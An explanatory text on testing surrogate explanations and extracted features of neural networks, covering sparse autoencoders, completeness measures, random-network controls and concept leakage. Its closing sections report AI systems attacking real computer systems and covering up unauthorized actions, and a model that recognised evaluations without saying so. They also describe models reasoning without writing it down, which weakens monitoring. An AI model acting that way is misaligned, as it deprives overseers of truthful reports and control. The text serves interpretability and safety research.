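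Changing the activations avoids editing the input. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) used such changes to test how well ordinary statistics predict a feature's effect. They studied four language models, each with a sparse autoencoder, on tasks such as naming a country's language and subtracting two-digit numbers. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and ran the tests on 1,755 others. For each feature, they fitted a straight line relating its score at the last token to the log-probability of the answer. The slope predicts how changing the feature should affect that log-probability.

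They compared this with a prediction from the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as the activations move slightly in the feature's direction. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the network. In the cow example, the gradient for the grass neuron is 0, while the fitted slope is 0.8.

| Model | Gradient as a share of the fitted slope (median) | Direction of change right, fitted line | Direction of change right, gradient |
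|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 21% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 22% | 91% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 17% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 35% | 97% |

The last two columns show results from switching off one feature at a time, excluding cases where the output did not change. The fitted line does worse than chance because a prediction of no change counts as wrong. On GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the line predicted almost no change for about a third of the features, even though switching them off did change the output. Nearly all of these features were active only at earlier tokens, which the line does not take into account.

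Guo and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap partly to the problem in the cow example, that a feature's score rises and falls with other activations that affect the output. In their smallest example, two activations are always equal and the output copies the second. A line fitted to the first activation predicts that it has an effect of 1, but its true effect is 0. They also prove that no statistic computed from the observed inputs and outputs can determine the effect of an intervention that moves the activations in a direction in which those inputs never vary.

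The gradient's success is less surprising than the line's failure, because the gradient comes from the same network and prompts as the intervention, and for a tiny change the two are practically the same calculation. The gradient was also far off for most features when the researchers moved activations by five times a feature's highest observed value, so for large changes one has to run the intervention itself.

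The difference affects which features someone building a surrogate would choose. In one example, which the researchers picked after seeing the results, Gemma-2-9B completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature that a statistical method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403. Across all models and tasks, features chosen by gradient had larger effects on held-out prompts than features chosen by correlation.

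A network may use a feature even when an intervention on that feature has no effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows this with a network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Setting either unit to 0 never changes the output, because the other still copies X. Someone who only switches units off one at a time would conclude that neither matters. But setting A to 1 when X is 0 changes the output from 0 to 1, which shows that the network responds to A. It is therefore worth switching features on as well as off, and changing several at once.

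### Are the features complete?

Testing features one at a time does not show whether there are enough of them. Completeness is how much of the network's output one can recover from a given set of extracted features. To measure it, split the network into two parts:

f(x) = g(h(x))

Here h stands for the layers up to the one under study, and g, which earlier stood for the surrogate, now stands for all the later layers. An encoder E turns the activations h(x) into features, and a decoder D turns features back into activations. One can try to recover f(x) from the features in two ways. The first is to fit a new function η, called a head, so that η(E(h(x))) is as close as possible to f(x). The second is to decode the features and run the network's own later layers on the result, which gives g(D(E(h(x)))).

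Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, relate the two in a paper from September. They call the typical difference from f(x) the completeness error for the best possible head, and the fidelity error for the original later layers. They prove that

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

The first inequality holds because decoding and then applying g is one of the possible heads, so the best head cannot do worse. In the second, the reconstruction error is the typical distance between h(x) and D(E(h(x))), and L is the largest factor by which g can magnify a change in the activations. If the decoder reconstructs the activations exactly, all three errors are zero.

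The two methods disagree when the features contain the necessary information but the decoder does not put it in the part of its output that g uses. In the cow example, let E keep only the grass neuron, and let D return that value for grass and 0 for cow. The later layers then receive 0 for cow in every picture and always output 0.1. This is wrong by 0.8 for half the pictures, so the fidelity error is about 0.57. The completeness error is 0 because a new head can compute 0.1 + 0.8 × grass, even though the network itself does not use grass.

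Running the original layers is therefore the stricter test, but a well-trained decoder can pass it for the wrong reason. Since grass and cows always appear together in the 200 pictures, the decoder can learn to fill in both neurons from the grass value. It then rebuilds every activation exactly, and both errors are zero. Setting the feature to 0 before decoding also removes the cow activation, so even this intervention seems to confirm the surrogate. The feature does affect the output, but "grass" is the wrong name for it. A photograph of a cow on a beach would reveal this, because the decoded activations would contain no cow and the output would fall from 0.9 to 0.1.

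In practice, the two methods may give similar results. Kůr and colleagues tested five ways of extracting features from a ResNet-50, with 5, 25 or 50 features each, and measured the errors on 12,500 photographs in each of three runs. New heads reduced the error of the original layers by at most about 9 per cent. But the researchers split the network near its end, so g was little more than a single weighted sum. The gap could be larger at earlier layers. Both errors can also be large even when the gap between them is small.

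#### A score based on correct answers

The idea of completeness in this sense comes from Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. They fit a new decoder, a small neural network with 500 hidden units, and keep the original later layers. Their score is

completeness = (accuracy using only the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the network − accuracy of guessing)

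If a network is right 80 per cent of the time on ten equally common labels, and predictions from the concepts alone are right 66 per cent of the time, the score is (0.66 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.8. The score uses the true labels, so it does not quite measure agreement with the network. It gives concepts no credit for reproducing the network's mistakes, although an explanation of the network should include such concepts. Kůr and colleagues compare outputs instead.

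A single missing concept can reduce the score to zero. In an example by Yeh and colleagues, a network outputs 1 if an odd number of concepts are present and 0 otherwise, and each concept is present in half of the inputs, independently of the others. Someone who knows all the concepts can always predict the output, but if even one is missing they can only guess, so the score drops from 1 to 0. A low score therefore doesn't mean that the concepts on the list are irrelevant.

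#### Complete features, poor surrogate

Completeness allows a head of any complexity, but a surrogate has to be simple. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict x × sin(x), plus some noise, from the single number x. The network reached an R² of 0.98. A weighted sum fitted to its outputs had a fidelity of −0.01, slightly worse than always predicting the average. The feature x is complete because the network receives no other input, so the low fidelity is due only to the form of the surrogate.

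Fidelity also depends on which inputs one tests. After the experiment on medical costs, Eshbaugh trained a network on Californian house prices from the middle 80 per cent of the income range, fitted a weighted sum to it, and tested both at the extremes:

| Income range | Fidelity | Typical error, network | Typical error, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
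| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The surrogate matches the network much less closely for low incomes than for the middle range. For high incomes, it matches the network as closely as in the middle range, but predicts prices better than the network does. One therefore has to test fidelity on the kind of input one wants to explain, since neither accuracy nor fidelity on familiar data is a substitute.

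#### Can one certify an autoencoder?

For language models, researchers often run the original later layers on activations rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) turn this into a certificate. They measure how well the model predicts text from rebuilt activations, how much this differs from its normal performance, and how often new text needs a feature that did not occur in an earlier sample. From these they calculate an upper limit on the original model's average prediction error. The autoencoder passes if this limit is lower than the error of guessing every token in the vocabulary with equal probability.

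Autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B passed the test with 2,000 to about 5,000 text samples. For Llama-3-8B, the result depended heavily on the layer. The original Llama-3-8B had an error of 5.29 bits per token, compared with 16.97 for random guessing.

| Layer | Error with rebuilt activations (bits) | Same most likely next token | Approximate number of samples needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
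| 4 | 15.72 | 0.8% | Can never pass |
| 16 | 10.72 | 18.1% | Can never pass |
| 20 | 8.73 | 36.2% | 450,000 |
| 24 | 7.90 | 46.6% | 150,000 |
| 30 | 6.21 | 67.0% | 5,000 |

Failing the test is more informative than passing it. At layer 20, the autoencoder passes even though the model's most likely next token changes almost two times in three. A surrogate built on those features would describe a rather different model. Some of this change may come from the test itself, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features per token. The autoencoders may not have been trained with that limit. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also state that their certificate does not test what individual features mean or cause.

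### Would a random network pass the same test?

A high score means little if an untrained network scores just as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using standard analysis, they found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper collects similar cases from AI, in which methods produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights.

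Its proposed remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on many random copies of the network and compute

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01. With 20 it is about 0.048, just enough for the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers applied this test to three well-known kinds of result:

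- **Sentiment.** In every layer of the language model BERT, a linear classifier could tell positive from negative film reviews much better than guessing. No layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 random networks.
- **Parts of speech.** A linear classifier could identify nouns, verbs and so on from every layer of BERT, but only the middle layers were significantly better than random ones.
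- **Geography.** In the small language model Pythia-160m, the vectors that represent place names before the first layer already predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of about 0.45. After random layers, it was still about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better, and by the last ones the difference from random layers was clear.

Random layers can preserve a lot of information that is already in the words. If a concept can be read from a trained layer no better than from a random one, then reading it there is no evidence that the layer learned it. The information may still be present, and the trained network may still use it. The paper suggests other controls for other questions, such as shuffling the labels, randomising a single block of layers, or using an earlier stage of training.

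Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on language models with random weights. In many settings, the descriptions of the resulting features scored about as well as those for trained models.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead used trained language models and made the autoencoder partly random. They fixed its encoder or its decoder directions at random values, or forced the directions to stay close to a random start. On four common measures, these versions came close to normal autoencoders:

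| Measure | Normal | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the activations' variance rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of the features' descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row matters most here because it is an intervention test, and the partly random versions passed it too. However, directions that had to stay close to their random start needed a cosine similarity of only 0.8 with it, so a direction could consist of 0.8 units of the random one and 0.6 units of something learned. The result therefore shows that these scores are not enough to validate an autoencoder's features, but not that the features are random.

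Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each reconstructed about 71 per cent of the variance. Three found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, almost all common ones, and the fourth found 43 per cent. A surrogate built on such features would lack most of the rare directions, and one could not tell this from the reconstruction score.

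### When a value carries more than its name

A feature can also make a surrogate look better than it is by carrying information beyond what its name describes. Researchers call this leakage and have studied it mainly in concept bottleneck models, networks that first compute values for a list of concepts and then predict the label from those values. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), such a model encodes the name of a basketball team in the value of the concept "young", which helps it predict "male".

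*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains that leakage arises when the concept values are probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Suppose the feature "striped" is 0.9 for zebras, 0.7 for tigers and 0.1 for other animals. Both zebras and tigers count as striped, but a decision tree can separate them by testing whether the value exceeds 0.8. The tree matches the network, but its reader concludes that zebras are "more striped" than tigers, when the difference might come from fur colour.

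*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here c is the yes-or-no answer, ĉ is the probability, and H is the uncertainty about the label y that remains once one knows them. If half of the striped animals are zebras and half are tigers, knowing only "striped" leaves one bit of uncertainty. The exact probability removes it, so leakage among the striped animals is one bit. This definition is strict because it would count the extra information as leakage even if the value accurately measured how much of the animal's coat has stripes, though a better name such as "share of coat striped" would solve the problem.

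*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes extra information about the label from extra information about other concepts. Both kinds are a problem for a surrogate. For example, if the value for "grass" also indicates whether there is a cow, the surrogate will attribute the cow's effect to grass.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (November 2026) uses two tests to check whether a model relies on information other than its concepts, a problem called leakage. The first test shuffles the concept labels among the training pictures and retrains the model. The labels then carry no information about the pictures, so a model that still predicts well must be passing information by another route. The second replaces the model's concept values with the true ones. If accuracy falls, the model was relying on something other than the concepts. The paper's own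 model showed no sign of leakage, whereas an existing model that learns concepts without hand labels leaked strongly through its continuous values.

The replacement test is easy to adapt to a surrogate. One labels the concepts by hand in a sample of pictures, fits the surrogate once to the extracted values and once to the hand labels, and compares the fidelity of the two fits on new pictures. If the extracted values give much higher fidelity, they contain information that the concept names don't describe. Using yes-or-no features from the start prevents most such leakage but also discards real differences in degree.

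### Concepts missing from the list

Leakage can hide the absence of an important concept, because other features carry its information. Even without leakage, a missing concept can distort a surrogate's explanation of the others. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the known concepts start to contradict each other.

They illustrate it with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and describes every place by its distance from the North Pole and from the South Pole. Getting closer to one pole normally means getting farther from the other. But someone who descends towards the centre of the Earth gets closer to both, which makes no sense without the concept of depth.

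To detect such cases, they compare the directions of two known concepts with each feature of a sparse autoencoder, counting only differences that affect the prediction. Suppose the two concepts have a similarity of −0.4 to each other, and similarities of −0.6 and −0.5 to some unnamed feature. The product of the last two is +0.3, so the unnamed feature links the concepts positively, although their direct similarity is negative. The signs conflict, and the size of the conflict is 0.3.

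In 600 simulations, concept bottleneck models were less accurate when a missing concept conflicted with the known ones than when it agreed with them. Networks free to use any information did equally well in both cases, so the conflict had not made the task itself harder. The missing concept also worsened the bottleneck models' estimates of the known concepts.

The researchers then tried two real tasks. In the first, detecting sarcasm in 28,000 headlines, the known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, and the missing concept was the intensity of the sentiment. In the second, distinguishing gulls from terns, the known concepts were white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and the missing concept was the wing pattern. In both tasks, adding the missing concept reduced the conflict between the other two. The evidence is thin, with a p-value of 0.0488 in each task from ten overlapping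 splits of the data. The researchers also knew in advance which concept was missing, so these tests don't show whether the method would lead someone to an unknown one.

A simpler precaution is to report a leftover term, which shows readers how much of the network's output the named features fail to account for. Suppose a network gives a picture a 0.90 probability of showing a cow. The surrogate starts from 0.10, adds 0.35 for horns and 0.20 for a muzzle, and lists the remaining 0.25 as unexplained.

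The difference between the original activations and their rebuilt version is also useful in interventions. Using the rebuilt version alone changes the network's output even if nobody has altered a feature. Guo and colleagues therefore add the difference back in, so that only the chosen feature changes.

However, completeness should be measured without the leftover. Kůr and colleagues point out that one existing method treats the leftover as an additional concept, which makes its reconstruction exact and its features complete by construction. They would count as complete even if the named features were useless. After measuring completeness, one should look at the inputs where the leftover is largest. For the surrogate that relied on grass, the cow on the beach would top that list, with a leftover of 0.8.

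## How far does the need for interpretable features limit surrogate explanations?

Schwalbe concluded in 2021, in the survey by Houben and colleagues, that the need for interpretable features heavily restricts where people can use surrogates. Networks often take pixels as input, and neither the pixels nor the networks' outputs usually provide interpretable features. Methods that extract concepts from labelled examples vary in fidelity, and methods that work without labels may find no meaningful concepts. Some of Schwalbe's claims have held up better than others since then.

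Pixels are still hard to interpret. *REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026) first trains a network with one hidden layer to imitate a deeper one, then groups the inputs by which of the imitating network's neurons they activate and fits a separate weighted sum to each group. For tables, these sums use the original columns. In the heart example, being over 60 might add 0.30 in a group of patients with chest pain and 0.10 in a group without it. For pictures, the sums use the outputs of filters that the imitating network has learned. Those filters have no names, so a reader who learns that filter 12 raises the probability of "dog" still doesn't know what the filter represents, as with x12 in the formula for cars.

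However, Schwalbe's claim is too pessimistic for text, which many of the networks people now want to explain take as input. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a software library for explaining language models, can treat tokens, words or sentences as features and uses words by default.

Language models also output more than label probabilities. Many write out their reasoning before they answer, and a surrogate could use a feature such as "the reasoning mentions a deadline". But Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI likewise found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A surrogate built on written reasoning will miss any reason the model does not write down.

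The claim about labelled examples is still true. Vision-language models have made labels much easier to get, but a concept vector still depends on the layer and the examples. Easier labelling does make it practical, though, to compute each vector several times and drop the concepts whose weights change sign.

Methods without labels still can't guarantee readable results, but they now produce them far more often than superpixels did. Cammarata argues, against some opposition, that most neurons are readable as they are. Another recent technique, the Jacobian lens, translates a layer's activations into words. A Jacobian is a table of rates, each giving how fast one number changes as another changes. The lens averages the tables from many tokens into one linear map per layer.

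Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some tokens contribute very noisy rates. Their improved lens groups similar activations, fits a table to each group, and gives little or no weight to groups that produce poor readings. It shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens. A surrogate could use "the lens reads 'Texas' at this layer" as a feature without anyone having to label an example or name a neuron. The method still has to filter out spurious words, so a person would want to check the reading with an intervention.

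Candidate features have thus become easier to get, but it is still hard to find out what they mean and whether the network uses them. Better features would also not resolve another of Schwalbe's objections, that the goals for a surrogate (accuracy, fidelity, consistency between training runs and comprehensibility) usually conflict. A global surrogate of a large network may need so many rules that nobody can follow it, even if the meaning of every feature is clear.

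### What different kinds of data offer

| Data | Where features come from | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | Named columns | Clear wording, undoing changes of scale | Cutting columns into ranges changes what the weights mean |
| Text | Words, phrases, sentences | Seconds of computing, but handwork for long prompts | A word's effect depends on other words |
| Scanned documents | Boxes from text-recognition software | Running that software | The explanation leaves out the background |
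| Photographs | Regions, concept vectors, a second network | From 30 pictures per concept to hundreds with marked areas | Regions don't carry over, or the network does not use the concept |
| Sensor signals and audio | Measurements such as heart rate or pitch | Experts to choose them, programs to compute them | The network uses a detail that nobody measured |
| Language-model activations | Neurons, autoencoder features, written descriptions | Minutes to hours of computing, then checking names | Names are too broad, or features change between runs |

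According to Poché and colleagues, highlighting the important words in a text takes 10 to 100 runs of the model, or 5 to 20 gradient computations, which usually means seconds. They report that a small search for concepts in the activations takes minutes on an ordinary graphics card, and a large sparse autoencoder can take hours. These figures exclude the time people spend checking whether the concepts are named correctly, which may well exceed the computing time.

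Signals have the same problem as pixels. A ten-second heart recording with 500 measurements per second consists of 5,000 numbers, and the 2,400th may fall on a heartbeat in one recording and between beats in the next. But doctors have names for many properties of such a recording, such as the heart rate and the intervals between parts of a beat, and a program can measure them. A surrogate that uses these measurements is readable, but it cannot describe an odd-shaped beat if none of them captures the shape. For speech, a transcript provides words as features but loses the tone of voice.

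### Pedestrian detection

In their part of the 2021 survey, Abrecht, Brockherde and Srivastava use pedestrian detection as an example of a task that nobody can specify in detail. It is hard to argue that a network detects pedestrians safely without a full description of correct behaviour to check it against. A surrogate could fill part of the gap by describing the conditions under which the network detects them.

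The first step is to decide which output to explain. A detector returns boxes with scores, and a pedestrian it has missed has no box. A practical solution is to start from pedestrians whom people have marked in test pictures and define f(x) as the highest score of any box that sufficiently overlaps the marked person, or 0 if there is no such box.

The choice of features depends on what the engineers want to know. To find out when the detector fails, they need properties of the scene, such as the person's height in pixels, how much of the body is hidden, the lighting and the person's posture. The marked boxes give the height and the camera's clock gives a rough idea of the lighting, but people or a vision-language model must label the rest. To find out what the detector relies on, the engineers need concept vectors for parts such as heads and legs, and must mark these parts in several hundred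 pictures. They would also have to check the vectors again for each new camera, since the survey lists changes in weather and camera set-up as causes of mismatch between training and use.

Suppose that a test set contains 10,000 marked pedestrians, and a decision tree with two tests divides them into three groups:

| Group | Pedestrians | Missed by the network | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least half visible | 8,000 | 80 | 1% |
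| Less than half visible, day | 1,500 | 75 | 5% |
| Less than half visible, night | 500 | 100 | 20% |

If the tree has to classify each group as "detected" or "missed", it will label every group "detected" and match the network in 97.4 per cent of cases. That fidelity is worthless, because a surrogate with no features would do equally well. The tree is useful only if it predicts the share of misses in each group. A safety engineer could then conclude that the network is weak at detecting partly hidden people at night, and collect more such pictures or have the car drive more slowly past parked vehicles after dark.

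The engineer could not conclude that the network handles clearly visible people well. Suppose 40 of the 8,000 use wheelchairs and the network misses half of them. The group's overall miss rate is still 1 per cent, and a tree without a wheelchair feature would not reveal the problem. Adding that feature would, but somebody has to think of it. The survey mentions carnivals and cycling events as situations that could confuse a self-driving car, and no list of features will cover every such case.

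The tree also does not show that darkness causes the misses, because night pictures may come from busier streets. Testing this requires pictures of the same scene in different light, which a simulator can generate. In the closed-course tests by Kenny and colleagues, the concept readings likewise suggested why a car kept stopping beside a cone that was no longer there. They helped diagnose a fault the team had already noticed, a more modest use than certifying that a car is safe.

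### Skin cancer

For a network that estimates from a photograph whether a mole is a melanoma, the natural features are the signs dermatologists look for, such as irregular streaks or an uneven network of pigment. Labelling these signs takes a dermatologist, unlike labelling legs or wheelchairs. Specialists may also disagree, and the survey describes medical images in which experts outline the same structure differently. If two dermatologists disagree about whether a streak is irregular, the feature has no single correct value to test against. Hospitals also use different imaging procedures, so a vector that works on one hospital's pictures may need checking on another's.

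Nicolson and colleagues found that classifiers for such signs were right at most 75 per cent of the time, compared with 80 to 90 per cent for irrelevant objects such as rulers. To see how this could affect an explanation, suppose irregular streaks and rulers each appear in 20 per cent of pictures, independently of each other. The network adds 0.40 to its estimated risk for streaks and 0.20 for a ruler. The surrogate receives yes-or-no features from two classifiers. The streak classifier is right 70 per cent of the time and the ruler classifier 85 per cent, whether or not the streaks or ruler are present.

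| Feature | Effect in the network | Marked pictures that really show it | Weight in the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular streaks | 0.40 | 37% | 0.11 |
| Ruler | 0.20 | 59% | 0.11 |

Of 1,000 pictures, 200 have streaks. The classifier marks 140 of these, but also 240 of the 800 pictures without streaks. The surrogate's weight for streaks is the effect of streaks on the network's output multiplied by the difference in how often streaks occur in marked and unmarked pictures, which is 0.40 × (140/380 − 60/620) ≈ 0.11. A doctor reading this surrogate would think that streaks and rulers matter equally. The doctor would also see no streaks in nearly two thirds of the marked pictures, and might blame the network for the classifier's mistake.

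The ruler is still the more useful finding. Someone can check it by photographing the same mole with and without a ruler and running the network on both pictures. If the estimates differ, the network has a fault, even if the surrogate that pointed to it was poor. Confirming that the network uses streaks is harder because nobody can remove them from a real mole, and editing them out of the picture may leave traces. Even a network that does use streaks could miss melanomas that have none. A clinical reviewer could therefore reject a network or order further tests based on a surrogate, but would need results from patients with known diagnoses to approve the network.

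### The audit of a language model

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used descriptions extracted by the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to help diagnose safety-relevant behaviours. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods, which was sensible because the descriptions can contain invented details.

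They also had AI agents investigate a model that its developers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with access to the written descriptions did better than those without, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. This tests whether the descriptions help somebody find a hidden fault, which clarity ratings cannot show.

The auditors read the descriptions directly and did not fit a surrogate to them. A description such as "The model believes this is a test" is useful to an auditor even without a formula that predicts the next answer. A surrogate would also estimate how much that belief changes the model's behaviour, but only if the feature had the same meaning across many conversations.

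### Alternatives when good features are missing

#### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an input by their importance to the output. Some methods compute how fast the output changes as each pixel changes, and others hide parts of the picture and record the effect. Neither approach needs names, labelled concepts or retraining. According to the 2021 survey, the first approach is often faster, and the second is not used more widely because it takes a long time to compute.

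The main drawback of heat maps is that they show which region mattered to the network but not what about it mattered. In Schwalbe's example of a sleeping person, the highlighted eyes could be open or closed. Abrecht, Brockherde and Srivastava add that there is no agreed definition of a good heat map, which makes methods hard to compare. If a map highlights the pavement next to a pedestrian, the network may be relying on the pavement, or the method may be faulty. They also note that most tests of heat maps used networks that label whole pictures, and they considered it an open question whether the methods would work as well for detecting objects.

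Highlights can also look reasonable when something is wrong. To illustrate their library, Poché and colleagues describe someone debugging a model that recognises emotions in text. The highlighted words seem plausible, but the model keeps making mistakes. A search for concepts then suggests that the model does not separate "fear" from "sadness" well. The concepts do not identify the cause either, but they narrow the search, and further checks show that two data sources had numbered the emotions differently.

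#### Networks with a concept layer

Developers can build concepts into a network instead of extracting them after training, as in the concept bottleneck models that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. If the step from the concepts to the answer is a weighted sum, people can read it directly, without a surrogate that might be unfaithful to it. An expert can also correct a concept the network got wrong and see how the answer changes.

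This requires training a network with concept labels, which may also reduce accuracy because predicting the concepts can conflict with predicting the answer (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026, *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*). It also does not explain an existing network. A company still developing a system could train it this way, but a hospital that has bought a finished one usually cannot retrain it.

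Hill and colleagues try to reduce both costs. They start with a concept embedding model, which improves accuracy by giving each concept two lists of numbers, one for when it is present and one for when it is absent. If p is the probability that the concept is present, the model passes on the mixture

p × (list for present) + (1 − p) × (list for absent)

They found that these lists contain details nobody had labelled. For example, a model trained only with the label "contains vegetables" may also distinguish onions from carrots. Hill and colleagues train one sparse autoencoder on the lists from pictures where the model predicts the concept, and another on the rest. They turn each autoencoder feature into a new yes-or-no label and train a second network on the old and new labels together. People then name each new concept by looking at the pictures in which it is strongest.

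The second network arranges the concepts in two levels. It estimates the probability of a general concept as

p = ½ × (p₊ + 1 − p₋)

where p₊ is the probability of the likeliest detail that implies the concept, and p₋ that of the likeliest detail that excludes it. If the network gives onions 0.9, carrots 0.3 and "fruit only" 0.2, the probability of vegetables is ½ × (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85. On several data sets, including realistic computer-drawn kitchens with exact labels, these networks were about as accurate as comparable ones, and corrections at either level improved their answers.

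The method reduces the need for labels, but naming the new concepts raises the same problem as naming any autoencoder's features. The final weighted sum also uses the mixed lists instead of the probabilities that readers see. With ten concepts and 16 numbers for each, the sum uses 160 numbers while the explanation shows ten, so a lot of extra information could leak into the prediction without appearing in the explanation.

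#### Testing without an explanation

One can also simply measure how often the network is wrong. If a detector finds all n pedestrians in a test and the cases are independent, the highest miss rate p still consistent with that result at 95 per cent confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The engineers therefore need about 3,000 cases with no misses to show that the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000. They need about 60,000 randomly chosen cases to show this separately for partly hidden people at night, who made up 5 per cent of the earlier test set, unless they deliberately collect 3,000 cases of such people.

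Collecting test data requires labels such as "night" and "less than half visible", the same features that the surrogate used. Testing therefore still needs interpretable features, but it is less demanding because the labels only have to describe the scene correctly, whether or not the network represents those features.

Tests do not show why the network fails, and they provide little information about conditions they left out. Programs that detect unfamiliar inputs can help with the second problem, although according to the 2021 survey, researchers had not yet studied them extensively for object detection. Houben and colleagues expect that the safety case for a complex system will often have to combine several methods, since most methods address only one weakness.

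### Anthropic's change of priorities

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to understand networks completely, by breaking them into readable components and describing how they work together. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

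Lindsey's reasons include incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Investigators then have to find out what a model was "thinking" when it acted and which parts of the situation influenced it. As models do more reasoning without writing it down, monitoring also has to rely more on their activations. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. Its December 2025 post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describes a change from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly and measuring progress by experiment.

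Neither team's decision shows that complete decomposition is impossible, and Anthropic has not stopped extracting features. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included new work on sparse autoencoders and described them as a valuable tool, and the improved Jacobian lens followed in October. The change does affect what counts as a good set of features. Understanding a network completely requires features for everything it does, but an investigation may need only a few, such as one for whether the model took its target for a real company or for part of an exercise. People can collect examples of both, compute a concept vector, and change the activations to see whether the model would have acted differently.

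A short list is enough to confirm a suspicion like this one, but not to rule out others. If the vector for "exercise" has no effect, the model may have acted for a reason that isn't on the list. Continuous monitoring also requires much greater accuracy than investigating one incident. If a feature wrongly signals a cover-up in 1 per cent of harmless conversations, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms in a million such conversations.
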